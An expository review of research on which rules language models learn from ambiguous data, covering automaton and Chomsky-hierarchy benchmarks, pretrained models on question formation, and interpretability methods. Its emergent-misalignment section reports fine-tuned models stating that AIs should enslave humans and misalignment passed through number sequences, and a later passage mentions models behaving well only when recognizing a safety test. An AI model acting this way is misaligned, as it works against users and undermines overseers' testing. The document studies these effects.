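A model can also be given an exact description of a language and asked to construct the automaton. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such problems from textbooks and websites and created 180 new ones, writing 60 by hand and deriving 120 from random automata. They checked each answer on all strings of up to six symbols and on 2,000 longer ones, and inspected it by eye.

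| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems, direct answer | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| New problems, direct answer | 21% | 59% | 29% |
| New problems, "reason step by step" | 17% | 52% | 23% |
| New problems, four construction methods | 24% | timed out | 54% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop on new problems mainly to memorization, because the models had probably seen the public problems or similar ones. But the new problems are also harder. A typical public problem requires the third symbol from the end to be an a, which takes an automaton with eight states. The researchers classed 41% of the new problems as hard, and the generated problems in that class need at least 13 states. A fairer test of memorization would compare public and new problems that need similar automata.

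Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all three scores here, unlike in the earlier experiment with GPT-5. The two comparisons measure different things, because Altabaa and colleagues switched a model's trained reasoning on and off, while Shelat and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt. Some answers also hit time or length limits, and Grok often returned nothing when told to try four methods.

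A wrong automaton is unusually informative because it is itself an exact rule. For the language of strings that have at least two symbols and end in *a*, one model built an automaton for all strings that end in *a*. This rival rule differs from the intended one only on the one-symbol string *a*. However, a model might judge strings by a different rule from the one it writes down. In another case, a model correctly described a language as strings ending in *ab*, then built an automaton for strings ending in *ba*.

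The researchers gave the models hints after a wrong answer. The first hint consisted of strings that the proposed automaton misclassified, which serve the same purpose as counterexamples in Angluin's L* algorithm. On easy problems, this hint was enough for the model to correct its answer in 57% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. On the hardest problems, 39% to 54% of the answers were still wrong after two further hints, the last of which identified the exact error.

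### Simulating machines step by step

ChomskyBench is a set of 115 tasks covering every level of the Chomsky hierarchy. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test 12 models from 2024 and 2025. In many tasks, the model gets a machine's rules and must report details of a run, such as the number of steps and the final state. An answer counts as accurate only if every part is right.

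| Level | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Context-free, one possible move at each step | 21% | 7% | 21% |
| Context-free, several possible moves | 29% | 19% | 24% |
| Context-sensitive | 25% | 21% | 7% |
| Recursively enumerable | 22% | 22% | 13% |
| All tasks | 28% | 20% | 21% |

In Dong and colleagues' results, o3 and GPT-5 did about as well on the highest level of the hierarchy as on the context-free tasks, so the paper's conclusion that accuracy falls steadily at higher levels isn't supported for these two models. Each level has only 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task can move a score by several points.

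The models did much better when they got credit for each correct part. With partial credit, o3 scored 56% and GPT-5 51%, about twice their strict scores. This suggests that they often simulated some steps correctly before making a mistake. Dong and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the wrong answers, and it rated the models' understanding of the terminology higher than their application of the machine's rules. This only weakly supports the same explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the models being tested.

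Some errors may come from the questions themselves. One published example, a machine that checks for palindromes, has two conflicting instructions for the same state and symbol. One is to keep moving right, and the other is to mark the symbol and turn back. Short comments give hints about when each applies, and the program that checks the answers chooses between them based on the direction of earlier moves. A model that resolved the conflict differently could simulate its version perfectly and still report the wrong number of steps.

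DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt. With 32 attempts, at least one was right on 39% of the tasks, but the most common answer was right on only 17%. The model could therefore sometimes produce a correct answer that it could not reliably pick out.

### What a prompt can reveal about a rule

Li and colleagues could choose their bracket networks' training data to exclude strings that distinguish the intended rule from other rules. Prompting a large pretrained model doesn't give this control, because the model has already been trained. Its training text probably contains a great many brackets in program code, at many lengths and depths, so a bracket string that is longer or more unusual than the prompt's examples may still resemble strings in that text.

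Pretraining makes it awkward to compare large models directly with small networks. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to name the closing bracket needed at each point in a string. The training strings had at most 40 brackets, with 30 types of bracket nested up to five deep. Their main model still got about 80% of the closing brackets right on strings of 100,000 brackets. They compared it with frontier models that received the task in a prompt, and with a version of Qwen3-4B that they trained further on the task. The small network's score shows how well it extended a rule from short strings, but a prompted model's score would also reflect what it had already learned about brackets.

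How a prompt presents the strings can also change the result. A token may contain several letters, so a model might not receive `abcab` as five separate symbols. Gupta and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting commas between the letters, but every model they could score did worse. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, fell from 79.5% to 60.7% on completion. In a separate check, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 made no errors when judging whether strings matched a simple pattern, so failure to distinguish the letters does not explain their low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no usable answer to 99.7% of the completion prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning.

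The pattern of a model's errors can sometimes show which rule it follows instead of the intended one, though a low score alone can't. Gupta and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on one automaton, in the version of the task that describes it with rooms and portals. The symbols a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 1 when the total so far is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. Two simple rules cover five ninths of the cases: an a leaves the output unchanged, and a b or c after an output of 1 gives 0. In the remaining cases, the previous output was 0 and the next symbol is b or c, so the model has to track whether the previous total left a remainder of 1 or 2.

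Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93.5% of the time where the simple rules apply and 43.8% elsewhere, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Its written explanations fit this pattern. The researchers read 60 of them and found the rule about a in 43 and the rule about b and c in 31. None described the automaton as adding up numbers.

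## Ambiguous training data and rule detection in large models

Researchers usually test which of several rules a large model learns by fine-tuning a pretrained model, or training it further, on a small data set that fits more than one of the rules. The outcome also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A 2022 version of the question-formation experiment shows how much pretraining can affect the result.

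### Pretrained models and the structural rule

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, BART and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, on data modelled on McCoy and colleagues' question task. Every training question fitted both the linear rule (move the first auxiliary) and the structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary).

A second task is to turn active sentences into passive ones. The structural rule moves the object to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun phrase there. Given "the yak near the newts amused my zebra", the structural rule produces "my zebra was amused by the yak near the newts", and the linear rule produces "the newts were amused by the yak".

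All the models, including one-layer networks trained from scratch, got at least 93% of familiar sentences completely right. The table covers sentences where the rules disagree and shows how often each model moved the word that the structural rule requires.

| Model | Pretrained? | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
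| Transformer | no | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | yes | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | yes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | yes | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | yes | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the networks trained from scratch moved the wrong word, they almost always moved the one the linear rule picks. The pretrained models were also much larger than these networks, so the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and repeated the fine-tuning. The best scores at any point were then 40% to 50% on English questions and 25% to 30% on English passives, so size alone did not produce the structural rule.

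Murty and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues later showed that transformers trained from scratch can also learn the hierarchical rule. Still, the comparison with random weights shows that pretraining can change which rule the same architecture learns from the same ambiguous data.

It is less clear whether pretraining gave the models a preference for the intended rule or showed them examples that single it out. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, and all 13 also fitted the linear rule. They estimate that mT5 saw about two pairs that distinguish the rules in all its English text.

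But a model doesn't need the pair, because a single question such as "has the yak that hasn't slept eaten?" is evidence of what English questions look like. Mueller and colleagues accept that the models had probably seen sentences with these structures, so their full training data may not have been ambiguous even though the fine-tuning data were.

mT5 also faced an ambiguity that the researchers used to study its method. They fine-tuned it on English passives, along with German sentences to copy, and then asked for German passives. The model could either form a proper German passive or apply the English steps to German words. It chose the English steps. It moved the right noun to the front but left the verb in the English position and the nouns in the wrong case, and it never produced a fully correct German passive.

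### Brackets before text

If models can learn a preference for structure from text, they might learn it more efficiently from a formal language. Earlier researchers briefly trained models of up to a billion parameters on k-Shuffle Dyck, a language of paired brackets that may cross, before ordinary pretraining. The models then learned from text more efficiently. The researchers attributed this to a grammatical preference carried over from the brackets.

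Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of text, and the benefit persisted. A 3-billion-parameter model first trained on brackets for 500 steps scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than one that skipped the brackets did after 84 billion. Using ordinary text for those 500 steps instead made little difference.

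The evidence for the explanation was weaker. In the main experiments, the researchers compared 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, and counted a gain as stable if it was larger than its variation during the second half of training. The average score on ten general benchmarks showed a stable gain in 10 of the combinations, and performance at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text showed one in 7. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model finds a grammatical sentence more probable than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, showed a stable gain in only one combination.

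Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the brackets teach models to retrieve information from far back in a text, since the model has to match each closing bracket to its opening one. Results from other starting tasks support this. Training first on successive states of a cellular automaton, which have no nesting but require looking up earlier cells, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for brackets. Training first on removing duplicates from a list, which only requires a record of what has already occurred, lowered it by 7.2 points.

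Noise could still be masking a small grammatical preference. In one long run, the effect on BLiMP went from +3.1 points at 42 billion tokens to −15.5 at 100 billion, and most configurations were run only once. BLiMP also doesn't test which rule a model adopts after training on ambiguous data. Fine-tuning these models on the question task would be a more direct test.

### Insecure code and its two readings

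The two rules for question formation are easy to write down. Fine-tuning data for a chatbot can also be ambiguous, but the possible readings are much harder to define. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. All 6,000 examples fit both a narrow reading, "write insecure code when a user asks for code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests".

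The two readings predict different answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers asked eight such questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

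Their control experiments changed which readings the data allowed:

| Fine-tuning data | Does "act against the user" fit? | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | yes | 20% of answers |
| The same code, but the user asked for it, for example for teaching | no | no similar effect |
| Secure code | no | no similar effect |
| Compliance with harmful requests | no | no similar effect |

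The second row is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the assistant's answers seem to express, as well as on their content.

This is the closest large-model counterpart to the bracket experiment, but neither reading predicts the 20% rate of misaligned answers. A model that followed the narrow reading would give none, and one that followed the broad reading would give almost only misaligned answers. A third reading, "act against the user in contexts that resemble the training data", fits somewhat better, because the fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python strings. With predictions this imprecise, almost any rate could fit some reading.

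The feedback also differs, because goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback and here the researchers deliberately trained the model on harmful answers. Betley and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as a separate phenomenon, partly because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal.

### What makes a fine-tuned behaviour spread

Stopping fine-tuning early does not seem to give a model the narrow skill without the misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 steps during fine-tuning. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code, and both their misalignment and their skill at the coding task continued to grow.

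Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that training robustly favours the broad reading, though only for the one data set and the schedules they tried. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work that instead adds a penalty to the objective, based on KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), to find updates that avoid broad misalignment.

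The checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts also affects the result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning different pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code made some more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the direction of the effect switched repeatedly during pretraining. This finding and the two-peaked outcomes across seeds in question formation both mean that one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about what a data set teaches.

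The persona, or character, that a model has during fine-tuning also affects how widely a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) set the persona with a fixed system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Across four behaviours and two models, a behaviour spread less widely the further the training persona was from the model's default one. Because the researchers varied this distance themselves, the result is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation alone. However, the strength of the relationship varied between data sets, and the researchers did not test other kinds of context.

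### Predicting mistakes from a known mechanism

These experiments show what a model learned only after someone tests it with the right questions. It would be useful to predict its behaviour from its internal workings instead, as Li and colleagues did with hierarchical heads in their bracket networks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to do this, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They predicted whether its answers would be correct after a change that should not affect the task, such as a new language or added typing errors.

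One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. An algorithm for this compares the price with each amount and answers yes if it passes both comparisons. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the model's internal vectors that carries an intermediate result. Swapping this part between two prompts should change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.
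2. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt and copy the same part into its runs on familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
3. If these runs now give the same answer as the unfamiliar prompt did, predict that the answer is correct, because it seems to come from the usual mechanism.

The researchers compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the vector at the end of the prompt. The scores below show how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one on the price task, where guessing would score 0.5.

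| Method | Familiar prompts | Lira instead of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar prompts but the worst after the currency changed, because the sign of correctness it had learned no longer worked. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes across five tasks. On one of the other two, an instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

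The method needs a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, although a partial one can be enough. For multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the researchers had only the shared answer format to work with, and the method did only slightly better than confidence. The method can also predict that an answer is wrong, but it does not identify the rule that produced the answer.

### CHIVE and behaviour in the wild

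The mechanism behind most behaviour of large models is unknown. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied such cases with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that runs a model on prompts mostly from real conversations and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs after each edit.

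In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With `max` = 10 and `min` = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also led to the mistake.

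The large model seems to follow a rival rule, reading the range from the names instead of working through the arithmetic. The names are probably a good guide in most code, so the two rules would usually agree, but they give different answers for this function. The edits show what the model's answer depends on, but not that ambiguous training data caused this dependence, because nobody counted how often the names were misleading in the data.

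Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test whether looking inside a model helps predict its behaviour. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if the change was at most 15 points.

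Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations (its internal vectors). One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004 (on the same scale as the scores above), and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result.

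The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see these in the conversation. It needed to know how they were connected. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Some outputs helped the agent and others misled it, and these effects cancelled out.

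Asking the model does not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models came to predict this about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But when they trained two models on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The models had learned to predict behaviour from the training examples and showed no sign of consulting their own internal states.

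### Why internals helped in one study and not the other

The two results are compatible because the researchers had different information and asked different questions. The bracket study makes a useful third case:

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Both rules, and which one similar networks followed | All or part of how the model solves the task | The behaviour and a proposed edit |
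| Use of internals | Read attention patterns | Swap parts of internal vectors | Read activations |
| Prediction | Which rule a new network follows | Whether an answer is correct | Whether an edit changes the behaviour |
| Compared with | Training settings | Confidence and probes | A strong model reading the conversation |

Huang and colleagues knew what to look for and could intervene to check that the model used it. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because changing the prompt or the activations would be close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison was also more demanding, since a capable language model can often guess a cause just from reading.

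The bracket study shows that reading a network's internals can be enough to detect its rule, without any intervention, if the meaning of a pattern is already known from other networks. Activation-reading tools have also helped researchers find behaviours that narrow fine-tuning had implanted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such training often leaves traces of concepts that stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt. An ordinary mistake depends on something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

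This makes the insecure-code models more promising targets than Gemma's arithmetic. Betley and colleagues cite another team's finding that such training strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the CHIVE results, argues that tools for examining a model's internals may be most valuable where prompt edits don't work. For example, a model might behave well only because it recognizes a safety test, and it is hard to write a test of serious harm that seems real. No one can check the tools' accuracy in such cases, so the post advises treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

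### What a large model lacks

When a network is tested on a bracket task, each answer is right or wrong by definition. Betley and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to score how harmful each answer was, and some answers could be classified either way. They also fine-tuned a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, and asked it their questions inside a web application it had to complete. Some of its answers were scripts that displayed "join my cult", which are both insecure code, as in the training data, and misaligned replies to the question.

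Rival rules are also harder to list, because a model can learn misalignment from data in which no reader would think to look for it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences that GPT-4o had written under instructions to be evil, leaving the instructions out of the training data. The models again became misaligned, most clearly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 might have hinted at misalignment in that data, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that sequences from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers remove numbers with known negative associations.

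Pretraining hundreds of large models separately would cost far too much. Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with different random seeds, which shows only the effect of chance in fine-tuning. Checkpoints from one pretraining run add some variety, but they share most of their training history.

Finally, researchers don't know exactly what a large model has seen, since even a search through 118 million sentences covers only part of its pretraining text. The question-formation experiment keeps the other advantages of a formal language task: exact answers, two named rules, and runs that take few resources to repeat. Its design would also work with newer and larger models, as long as researchers treat the outcome as a result of both pretraining and fine-tuning.
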